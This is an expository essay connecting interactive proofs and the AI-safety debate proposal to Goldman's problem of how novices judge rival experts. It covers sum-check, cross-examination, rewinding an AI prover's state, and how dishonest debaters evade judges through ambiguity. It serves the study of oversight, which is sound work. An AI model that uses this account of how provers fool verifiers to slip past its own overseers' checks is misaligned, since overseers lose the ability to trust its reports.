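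Shamir had to handle claims that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply", such as the claim that the first player can force a win at Hex. In arithmetic, "for every x" means multiplying the value at x = 0 by the value at x = 1. If the two values are a and b, "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0 only when both are 0. But each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomials, so after 40 steps the prover might have to send a formula with a trillion terms, which the verifier couldn't read. Shamir kept the degree low by adding extra variables. Alexander Shen later found a simpler method, which replaces x² with x. This doesn't change any value that matters, because 0 and 1 are their own squares.

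Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) shows that a polynomial-time verifier who uses randomness and interaction can check answers to exactly the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. The easier part to prove is that such a verifier can check no others. Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16* (2007) explains that a method with polynomial memory can calculate the verifier's chance of accepting, and so can answer any question that has an interactive proof. Barrington and Maciel's *Lecture 14* (2000) compares the theorem with games. A verifier who asks random questions can settle the same problems as a clever opponent in a game, which is the situation that debate between two experts tries to create.

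### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. He needs only polynomial memory, but he may need an astronomical amount of time. Knowing that his claim is true is also not enough. In the sudoku example, an expert who has worked out that there is no solution must still answer questions about sums of up to 2⁷²⁸ terms, and most of those questions concern values that correspond to no grid. Lund and colleagues note that the prover in their protocol has to answer counting questions even when the original claim is only that no solution exists. They leave open whether he could manage by answering questions of the same kind as the original. Similarly, an honest surgeon could be right about a nerve and still fail an examination that was much harder than the question about the nerve.

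The verifier must calculate without error. If she makes a mistake in even one of 729 rounds, she will probably reject an honest prover, because her numbers will no longer match his. Someone who makes a mistake in only one round in a hundred, on average, has less than a one in a thousand chance of completing all 729 correctly. A computer would make fewer mistakes, but then she has to trust the computer and whoever programmed it.

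The claim must also be a statement in a formal language, and the verifier must know that the statement expresses what she wants to check. "The nerve will not recover on its own" is not in a formal language. If a doctor turned it into a formula, the patient could check the formula's consequences but would have to take his word that it described her nerve.

Even a precise claim may lack the structure that the method needs. Suppose a sealed box answers yes or no to each of a trillion questions, and the prover claims that it never answers yes. The verifier can ask the box a thousand of them. If the claim is true and the procedure is complete, she will usually accept after talking with an honest prover. But at least one of the trillion questions has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being asked. If the box answers yes to that question alone, a liar can say exactly what the honest prover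 would have said about a box that never answers yes, and the verifier will accept almost as often as before. So no procedure of this kind is both complete and sound.

Theorists call such a box an oracle. Lance Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some claims that no solution exists cannot be proved interactively, and Lund and colleagues point out that their theorem does not carry over to oracles. Sum-check works because the verifier can see the formula for g and so can calculate g(40,7), although the original question only involved 0 and 1. The verifier cannot do this with a human oracle, a person who answers questions without showing how they reach the answers, because nobody can ask a person what they would conclude if a statement had a truth value of 40. In the example of the box, the verifier would need somebody else who knew which question to ask.

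### What the verifier gains

Where the theorem applies, the expert's sincerity doesn't matter, because soundness holds even against provers who want to deceive. Source-based methods can't avoid the problem of sincerity, since, as Guerrero pointed out, credentials are very weak evidence of it. The verifier of the two graphs also comes closer to meeting Guerrero's safety condition than a patient who happens to believe an honest surgeon, because the verifier would almost certainly have caught a dishonest prover.

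One in a million is the chance that a liar passes the test. The chance that the claim is false after the prover has passed also depends on how likely the claim was before. If the verifier starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim, 20 correct answers move them to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Each correct answer doubles the odds in favour of the claim, so a verifier who started at a million to one against would need ten more rounds to reach the same point.

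It is disputed whether she then knows that the claim is true. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* argues that if such evidence gives her knowledge, then the owner of a lottery ticket also knows it will lose, which most people deny even when there are a million tickets. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, sees a difference between the two cases. The owner's only evidence is that the lottery has many tickets, which he would have even if his ticket were the winner. But the result of a good random test depends on whether the claim is true. If the two graphs had been isomorphic, the prover would almost certainly have given a wrong answer.

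Like the dinner host, the verifier may understand nothing about why the claim holds. *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science* (Bledin 2007) imagines a cat who wants to convince a mouse that a path runs through his maze from the north gate to the south gate, without showing him the path. The cat puts the mouse at a random spot, the mouse names one of the gates at random, and the cat leads him there. If no path joins the gates, the cat can reach at most one of them from any given spot, so he fails at least half the time. After enough rounds the mouse can be confident that a path exists, but he still could not find his way through.

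Goldwasser and colleagues defined a zero-knowledge proof as one that gives the verifier nothing she could not have calculated quickly for herself, apart from the fact that the claim is true. The graph and wine tests both have this property as long as the verifier follows the rules, because she already knows the right answer to every question she asks and learns only that the prover knows it too.

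People who study mathematics disagree about whether this lack of understanding is a defect. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject evidence from random tests while accepting other imperfect proofs. According to Easwaran, Fallis considers understanding nice but not required, since journals publish many deductive proofs that explain very little. Fallis's later examples include the Miller-Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen smaller numbers to check whether a large number is prime. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will show this, so 15 trials leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error. Mathematicians also accept the proof that classifies all finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, although it is about 10,000 pages long and almost certainly contains some invalid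 steps.

Easwaran replies that ordinary proofs have a social advantage, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced by considering its steps, without relying on the author's word. A published Miller-Rabin test is not transferable. If the large number is not prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to reveal it, and a dishonest author could print a hundred of those and say that he had picked them at random. Fixing a list of smaller numbers in advance would not entirely solve the problem, because the author might then be able to look for a large number that happened to pass.

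Easwaran does not discuss interactive proofs, but his objection applies to them with more force. Suppose a sum is 5 and the prover in a sum-check claims that it is 6. He sends 4x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5. The verifier picks x = 0, which gives 1. The prover sends y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. She picks y = 7, and both his formula and g(0,7) give 7. Every check succeeds although the claim is false. A verifier who picked 0 at random was unlucky, but a reader of the record cannot tell whether she did so or arranged the choice with the prover. Anyone could likewise write out twenty rounds of the graph test, with all answers correct, without a prover.

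Jeffrey Jackson disagrees with Easwaran about Miller-Rabin. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), he argues that the random numbers an author used are only part of the result's history, like how the author first proved a lemma. The author passes on the claim and a method, and readers can choose their own random numbers until they too are convinced. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, also denies that transferability justifies rejecting random tests altogether. But Jackson's answer works less well for interactive proofs, because repeating Miller-Rabin takes only a computer, while repeating the graph test requires the prover, who may be unavailable or unwilling to answer.

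Some random checks avoid this problem. Lund and colleagues describe "publishable proofs", which the prover writes down once and a reader can check years later with random choices of her own. But theorists do not know how to turn every interactive proof into a publishable one. If a patient could somehow test her surgeon with one of the remaining proofs, the transcript would not be enough to convince her sister. The sister would have to question the surgeon herself or trust the patient to have asked the questions at random and reported the answers honestly. Trusting the patient in this way would not require her to judge anyone's medical knowledge.

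## The view that two rival experts can expose each other

A second expert would solve the problem of the sealed box that answers yes to only one of a trillion questions. If the first expert claims that the box never answers yes, a rival who knows the box equally well and wants to prove him wrong can name that question, and the verifier has to ask the box only once. If the claim is true, no such question exists for the rival to name.

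Proponents of debate want to use this idea on a large scale. They would have two experts argue against each other in front of a judge who knows far less than either, under rules that let the one who is right win.

Theorists studied such contests long before anyone thought of them as a way to check experts. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer described "alternation", a form of computation in which some steps succeed if at least one option does and others succeed only if every option does. It works like a game in which one player chooses at the first kind of step and an opponent chooses at the second. Alternating computations that take polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games in which two competing provers try to persuade a weak referee.

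### The rules and the theorem

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest debate as a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob both see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Each debater cares only about winning. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each statement only has to answer the one before it. If Alice dropped the passport argument and suggested Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali would still be a better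 answer than Alaska.

The full case for an answer is like a tree in which every point branches into all the possible replies. A debate follows one path through the tree. The judge can learn something about the rest from this path because each debater picks the branch that is best for their own side, so a debater who loses with their best replies would also have lost with any others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who watches two professionals play one game learns which of them is probably stronger, even if she can't tell whether any single move was good, because she only has to know the rules and count the score.

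"AI Safety via Debate" rests its whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and says that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In complexity theory, however, the paper can prove that the side with the right answer wins.

Suppose the judge follows a polynomial-time method H, which reads the question q and the debate and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Alice says that the answer to q is yes. In a debate of two statements, she says x and Bob replies y. Consider the formula

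∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is a statement x such that, whatever y Bob replies, the judge sides with Alice. If the formula is true, Alice can say this x and win. If it is false, then every x has at least one reply y that makes the judge side with Bob, and Bob can give that reply. So one of the two always has a winning strategy, and the formula's truth determines which. The same reasoning applies to longer debates, whose formulas alternate between "there is" and "for every" once per statement.

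We still need to show that every question in PSPACE has a formula like this. Take a method that uses 1,000 bits of memory. The memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, so the method either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes" and writes down what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, her claim about at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice then writes down the contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge has read about a million bits, although the computation may have more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

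Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Shamir had already shown that a single prover can reach PSPACE, so a second expert does not enlarge the class of formal problems that a novice can settle. But debate needs no random numbers or arithmetic with polynomials, and the proof takes only a few lines. The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

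### Counting primes with a rival

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate halving. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million.

The judge asks Alice to split her total between the lower and the upper half of the range. Alice correctly says that there are 41,538 primes up to 500,000. She then has to say that the upper half contains 36,962, because the judge would notice if her two figures did not add up to 78,500. The true figure is 36,960. Bob says that her count for the upper half is false, and she has to split that count too.

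If Alice keeps both extra primes in the upper half each time and Bob follows her there, only 31 numbers remain after fifteen halvings. The table shows the start and the end of the debate.

| Halvings | Range still in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 78,500 | 78,498 |
| 1 | 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 36,962 | 36,960 |
| 15 | 999,970 to 1,000,000 | 4 | 2 |
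| 16 | 999,985 to 1,000,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 999,993 to 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 999,997 to 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 | 999,997 to 999,998 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 999,997 | 1 | 0 |

At the seventeenth halving, Alice puts one of her two extra primes in each half. Both counts are then false, and Bob can attack either. In the end she has to claim that 999,997 is prime, which looks plausible, but it is 757 times 1,321. The judge can check this by dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000, or Bob can supply the factors so that the judge only has to multiply them. The judge has done twenty additions and tested one number.

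If Alice had said 78,498, Bob could not have won. She would have given the true count for every half, so whichever halves he chose, she would have ended up defending a true claim about a single number.

The judge needs Bob to choose the halves, because random choices would lead to one of Alice's two false claims about single numbers with a probability of only about two in a million. Bob also has to choose correctly each time. Alice's count of 41,538 for the lower half is true, so if he objected to it in the first round, she could win by telling the truth from then on. Bob therefore needs to know how many primes there are in every range that comes up. Other parts of the theory deal with honest experts who know less.

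### Making an expert commit to every step

Alice gave her counts one at a time, after hearing Bob's objections. She could instead commit to everything before Bob says anything. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-examination and uses it to work out how little a judge needs to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time.

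For example, Alice and Bob might disagree about the result of a computation with 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million. Each gate takes two bits and returns one according to a fixed rule, such as "1 if both are 1". Alice says the computation ends with 0, and Bob says it ends with 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate at which he thinks she went wrong. This takes 20 bits.
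3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, 23 bits in all, and checks whether the three values obey the gate's rule.

Bob wins if they do not. He also wins if he points to the last gate and Alice has written 1 there, because she has then admitted he is right. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the computation really ends with 1, Alice must either write 1 at the last gate or write a wrong value somewhere. The earliest gate with a wrong value has correct inputs, so its value breaks the rule, and Bob can point to it. If the computation really ends with 0, Alice writes the correct values and Bob has nothing to point to.

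In general, the judge has to read log₂ s + 3 bits, where s is the number of gates in the computation, so doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. No method can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads only ten bits, using each to decide where to look next, has fewer than 1,024 possible places to look. Letting the judge toss coins hardly lowers this minimum, which is about 20 bits for a question of a million bits.

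Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems for which the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed help sheet of polynomial length for each question length. The main step in the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's own calculation of who won, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge then checks only one gate of the calculation.

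The figure of 23 bits leaves out most of the work. Alice has to write down more than a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one among them. The judge also needs to know what the gate Bob names does and which two gates feed into it, so somebody must have drawn up a plan of the whole computation that the judge trusts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and list debaters with limited power and questions about human values as open problems. Their count also treats all bits alike. A patient can instantly read a bit that records whether a scan shows a bulging disc and still have no idea whether it is right.

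Sometimes there are too many steps for Alice to write down. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed a way to hold her to them anyway. They were part of an OpenAI team that had people debate physics puzzles in 2019, and they noticed that dishonest debaters often used ambiguous words to avoid being caught.

One of their puzzles was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does sink lower and displace more water, but that doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would cause a spill, but there is no increase. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could use the meaning that made that step true.

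The rule that Barnes and colleagues introduced lets Bob question a copy of Alice as she was just after she made her claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which meaning Alice will need later. Bob asks whether the iceberg includes the air. If the copy says no, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. He may ask several times, perhaps ten, and can show the judge if the answers differ.

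"Cross-examination" thus has two uses, but in both, Alice has to settle on her whole argument before she knows where Bob will attack it. The version with copies covers a larger class of problems, NEXP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that someone can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger.

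For example, suppose a graph has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a short formula says which of them are joined by a line. Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The colouring is too large to write out, so Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so neither can adjust its answer to fit. If no proper colouring exists, any fixed set of answers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob shows the judge that pair. The judge could question the copies without Bob, but if only one line in 2¹⁰⁰ joined two points of the same colour, random questions would almost certainly miss it.

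This requires a Bob who can predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues can assume this because their debaters stand for two copies of one AI system, which know the same things. Two doctors do not know each other so well, and nobody can copy them. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues instead suggest teams of two. Alice's partner waits outside the room, later reads the debate only up to the disputed claim, and answers the same question. If Alice's answer differs from her partner's in a way that favours her current position, she has probably changed her story. This resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the method.

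### A human judge as a black box

The theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, but a patient is not one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* instead models human judgment as an oracle that any computation can consult in a single step.

The proof of the debate theorem needs almost no alteration after this change. It uses H only once, to get a verdict at the end of the debate, and does not depend on what happens inside H, so H can include questions to a person. If Alice can make a statement that keeps this person on her side whatever Bob replies, she wins by making it. Otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to any statement she makes. The debaters must be able to consult the person too, or to predict the answers.

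A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, because sum-check needs the value of a formula at numbers such as 40, and a human oracle cannot supply that value. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle shows that no cleverer one-prover method would work for all oracles.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain a newer impossibility result of this kind by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Some conclusions depend on all of the oracle's answers. Suppose the oracle gives a random yes or no to each of a million questions, and an expert claims that the number of yes answers is odd. Changing any one answer would make the claim false, so a verifier with one prover would have to check them all. Two debaters can settle the claim by repeatedly halving the set of questions. In each round, Alice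 says whether the number of yes answers in each half is odd or even, Bob names the half he says she has wrong, and they continue with that half. After twenty rounds, the judge asks the oracle the one question that remains.

Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise "in order to be relevant to AI safety". The argument is about human judgment rather than AI, so it applies equally to a layperson with two doctors. She contributes to the verdict by answering some small questions, not by supplying a formula for her judgment.

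Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. A debate therefore leads to the conclusion that follows from those judgments, including the mistaken ones. If the patient would call a certain shadow on the scan harmless, the debaters have to argue as if it is, and how much damage such errors do is a separate question.

Another objection, from Chen and colleagues, is that debate works only if the two debaters have the right incentives and equal abilities and one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. When two experts take opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, but that expert may be less skilled or may not care much about winning. And two surgeons who both prefer to operate may never disagree in front of the patient.

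Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to assume that at least one debater never lies. They argue that if a judge who assumes this prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one, then debaters who play to win will be honest, so it does not matter how the judge would treat two liars. This is a good argument about AI systems that learn by playing many debates against each other. A patient's doctors have not been trained this way, so it matters a great deal to her whether one of them is both right and willing to argue.

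### Conditions under which one expert is enough

Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which a verifier who has to consult an oracle needs only one expert. Their first condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. To support a false conclusion, the expert must then falsify more than that fraction, so the verifier has a good chance of catching him with a few random checks.

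Suppose an expert claims that most of 1,000 old scans show a certain condition, when only 400 do. To support this claim, he has to mark at least 101 scans wrongly. The patient picks 20 at random and pays an independent radiologist, who acts as the oracle, to check them. The chance that the expert marked all 20 correctly is about 12%. With 80 scans, it falls below one in 4,000.

The expert must fix all his markings before she picks the 20, since otherwise he could mark those 20 correctly and falsify the others. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, a short string that he could not make fit a different list without an infeasible amount of computing. This protocol is safe only against provers with limited computing power. Their other protocols include some that are safe against any prover, but the verifier has to do more work.

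They argue that robustness is a natural requirement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers did does not mean much. One could also make a task more robust by rewording the questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This is convincing for the scans, but many claims people consult experts about are not robust. Chen and colleagues open with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If a contract has 1,000 passages and one of them would ruin the client, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. Asking several lawyers about each passage makes each answer more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on all 1,000 passages. An opposing lawyer who knows about the bad passage would point to it. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

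The second condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to consult the oracle only once, at a random point. This is the method behind sum-check, and it again requires an oracle that can answer questions about points such as 40. A database can meet the condition after a standard mathematical extension, but a radiologist cannot.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with something closer to the copies that Barnes and colleagues proposed. If the prover is an AI system on a machine that the verifier controls, she can save its state just after it has settled on its answers and restore that state before each question. The prover then answers every question as if it were the first, so it cannot fit its answers to one another. The method needs no cryptography and works even against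 provers with unlimited computing power. But it still assumes a robust computation, and it fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset.

Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a program that guesses the digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many guesses. When the vote involved 67 million guesses, the verifier typically had to check only 80 of them, and a false result had less than one chance in a trillion of passing. The test was favourable because they had selected images on which the majority was clear. They concede that for a simple majority the verifier could estimate the result without the prover, using about as many guesses of her own. The protocol is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, which they did not in this task.

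A patient cannot return her surgeon to an earlier state, and he will remember what she has already asked. She could ask him to write down all his reasons before she decides which to show another doctor. That would prevent him from changing them later, but she would still have to choose the right ones.

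## Goldman's two experts written as a debate game

Goldman considers a full debate, in which each expert defends one view and attacks the other while a novice listens. This is close to the game that Irving and colleagues later proposed. Often, though, the novice never hears the experts' arguments, because they give only their conclusions or defend them in a journal she does not read. Goldman and the theorists of debate agree that she can learn something from a full debate, but they disagree about what she learns and why.

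### Direct and indirect justification

In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a listener becomes justified in believing an argument's conclusion because she is justified in believing its premises and in believing that they strongly support it. Suppose the second doctor tells the patient that the surgeon has been looking at the wrong scan, and shows her that the name on it is not hers. She can read the name and understand why it matters, so she has to take very little on his word.

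Most of what doctors say about nerves is different. The premises are esoteric, and the doctors will usually also disagree about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman therefore thinks that a novice will rarely get direct justification from two experts who contradict each other, and will find it hard even to become justified in trusting one conclusion more than the other.

Indirect argumentative justification depends on how the experts perform. Suppose the second doctor offers an apparent rebuttal whenever the surgeon gives evidence for operating, but the surgeon never manages to rebut the second doctor's evidence for waiting. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, by which he does not mean greater debating skill. The patient cannot tell whether the second doctor's rebuttals are true, or how strongly his own evidence supports waiting. She can only see which arguments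 were answered. Goldman suggests that she may still reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the second doctor knows more about the question or has a better way of using what he knows.

She first infers what best explains the two doctors' performances, which philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. If the best explanation is that the second doctor has more expertise, she then infers that his conclusion is more likely to be true, without having to judge the medicine herself.

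### The patient's dispute as a game

The table sets out what changes when we turn Goldman's case into a debate game.

| | Goldman's two experts | Debate game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A novice and two people who claim to be experts | A judge and two debaters who know far more than the judge |
| Moves | Evidence and rebuttals, in any order | One answer each, then short statements in turn |
| What the novice sees | The arguments, the experts' manner, and anything she can find out about them | The question, the answers and the statements |
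| Who wins | Nobody officially, but the novice may come to trust one expert more | The debater the judge picks |
| Payoffs | Whatever the experts care about, such as fees or reputation | One debater's win is the other's loss |

Under the rules of the game, the patient's two doctors might argue as follows about whether her nerve will recover without surgery:

1. The surgeon says no, and the second doctor says yes.
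2. The surgeon says that the bulging disc next to the nerve has grown since the winter.
3. The second doctor says that it has not, because the radiologist measured 6 millimetres in both January and May.
4. The patient reads the radiologist's two reports and finds 6 millimetres in both. The surgeon has no reply and loses.

The last step is exoteric, since anyone can compare two numbers. The patient has direct justification for believing that the measurements are the same, but she learns very little about her nerve from this alone. A bulge that stays the same size might still do lasting damage, and there may be other reasons to operate.

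The rest of her warrant comes from the claim that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy. If the nerve could not recover without surgery, the surgeon could have opened with a reason that the other expert could not rebut. He opened with the growth of the bulge, which the other expert did rebut, so if he played as well as anyone could, he had no better reason to give.

In Goldman's account, the patient would instead conclude that the second doctor probably knows more. The game gives her no reason to think so, because the surgeon may know just as much and have lost because he was defending a false answer. If the doctors swapped sides and both played perfectly, the same answer would win again, this time with the surgeon defending it. If the debate measured expertise, the second doctor would win again, even though he was now arguing for surgery. With real doctors, the result would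 probably depend both on which answer is true and on which doctor knows more.

An amateur who judges two Go professionals by which one wins is reasoning like Goldman's novice. But Irving and colleagues also point out that two players can play the game out to settle whether the first player can force a win. If both play perfectly, the amateur can learn about the starting position from the score, but not which player is stronger.

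### Why an unanswered point counts

Goldman's novice sees that one expert has rebutted the other, but she cannot tell whether the rebuttal is any good. The surgeon could answer every point with an irrelevant technical remark and the patient might not notice, which was Levy and Guerrero's objection. In the game, the second doctor can attack a bad reply like any other statement, and the two doctors continue until they reach something the patient can check, so an empty reply only delays the surgeon's defeat.

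The judge also cannot decide the game by counting unanswered points, since nobody can answer the last statement, however bad it is. Irving and colleagues would ideally let a debate continue until one debater resigns, having concluded that another statement would not change the judge's mind. They would not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, since the judge in their holiday example might have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

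Under the game's rules, a debater who switches arguments has admitted defeat, but good experts do switch. When the surgeon learns about the two measurements, he might say, "You're right, but look at how much muscle she has lost in that leg." This could be a much better reason to operate. Irving and colleagues concede that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They are interested in debaters who already use the best arguments available, and two doctors who have just met to discuss a patient are unlikely to be doing that yet.

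### Polish

Goldman mentions some weaker signs of expertise. If the second doctor responds quickly and smoothly, he may already have worked out answers to the surgeon's points. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, so Goldman calls the use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter."

The legal scholar Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, is more pessimistic. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve people who are not mathematicians who hear both sides and decide. Brewer thinks American courts do something disturbingly similar with scientific testimony. Judges and jurors usually cannot assess the science, so they go by the experts' credentials, reputation and demeanour, and he calls the resulting judgments "epistemically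 arbitrary".

Goldman cites Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially bad guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in ancient Greece, where sophists taught rhetoric for money, and exists today in legal systems where opposing sides present their own witnesses. If jurors trust a confident manner, lawyers will look for confident experts and coach the rest, until jurors can learn nothing from a witness's confidence.

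To see how much this matters, suppose each doctor has to answer one point. The doctor who is wrong fails to answer with probability 0.5, and the doctor who is right fails with probability 0.2, independently of each other. The patient initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. She then sees the other doctor answer but the surgeon fail to. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the surgeon is wrong and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if he is right, so the odds are 4 to 1 that he is wrong.

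With these numbers, there is a 50% chance that both doctors answer or that neither does, in which case she learns nothing and the odds stay even. If she tosses a coin in those cases and otherwise sides with the doctor who answered, she will pick the right one 65% of the time.

If coaching makes the wrong doctor as good at answering as the right one, the chance that only the surgeon fails is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 whether he is right or wrong. The odds are then even, and the patient might as well toss a coin every time. More coaching could make things even worse, as the third row of the table shows.

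| Invented case | Wrong expert leaves a point unrebutted | Right expert leaves a point unrebutted | Odds that the only expert to fail is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No polish | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Polish makes the rates equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 |
| The wrong expert is the smoother one | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 to 9 |
| Perfect play in the debate game | 1 | 0 | Certain |

In the third case, the expert who fails to answer is more likely to be right. This could easily happen if the honest answer to a hard question is "we don't know yet" and the dishonest expert never says that.

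The patient does not know which row applies to her doctors. If she thinks the first two rows are equally likely, the odds that the surgeon is wrong are 0.28 to 0.13, or a little over 2 to 1. To do better, she would need such doctors' track records in earlier debates where the truth later came out, which novices can rarely get.

The last row describes the game in the theorem. There, the wrong side always ends up without an answer and the right side never does, so a single loss shows which side is wrong. The surgeon's polish makes no difference if the patient reads the reports correctly, because the radiologist wrote 6 millimetres both times. If the doctors play well but not perfectly, and the one who is right wins nine debates out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 that the winner is right.

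People who design debates can also hide the experts' manner from the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which proposes experiments with people as both debaters and judges, recommends showing judges a finished transcript, mainly to hide "tells" such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make up a lie. Tells could let honest people win for reasons that would not apply to AI systems. A patient has no reason to ignore a tell she can recognise, but a transcript would protect her from a surgeon who lies confidently.

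### What the game requires of the experts

The game works only if one of the two experts is right. If the surgeon recommends an operation and the second doctor recommends exercises, but the pain comes from the patient's hip and neither will help, the game would still produce a winner. The patient can avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the operation will relieve the pain, and having the doctors take opposite sides. But if the answer is no, she still does not know what will help.

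Both experts also have to know the field, because the patient does not know which doctor is right, and the one who is right has to be able to find the winning replies. It makes no difference how little the other doctor knows, since a winning strategy works against any opponent. If only the surgeon knows the field, she learns little from his victory, because he could probably have beaten the second doctor from either side.

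Goldman's inference, by contrast, works best when the doctors differ greatly in expertise, because the patient uses that difference to explain their uneven performance. If she already knew that they were equally expert, she would need another explanation.

Under Goldman's main definition of an expert, two people who disagree about most of a field can hardly be equals, because someone who is largely wrong is not an expert. But Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert needs only a thorough knowledge of the evidence and of what others in the field think about it. An expert in this sense can be a strong debater for the wrong side. For example, a doctor who is mistaken about nerves may still know every study that seems to support him.

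Every dispute must end in a step the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a game that avoids this problem. Two people look at a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one of them lies about which it is. They can draw rectangles on the hidden picture and argue about what is in them, and at the end each may reveal one pixel. The honest player can narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until a single pixel exposes the liar. Honest players won most of the informal games. This result may not hold for more practised liars, since a judge could expose a human liar by giving both players fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible.

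Doctors often disagree about things they cannot reduce to anything as easy to check as a pixel. The surgeon might say that in his experience nerves like the patient's do not recover, and the second doctor might say that in his they do. If each cited a study, the patient could read the recovery rates but could not tell whether the people studied were enough like her. Goldman says a statement is esoteric only relative to a person's epistemic position, so a debate that ends in a statement a nurse can check may not end in one the patient can check.

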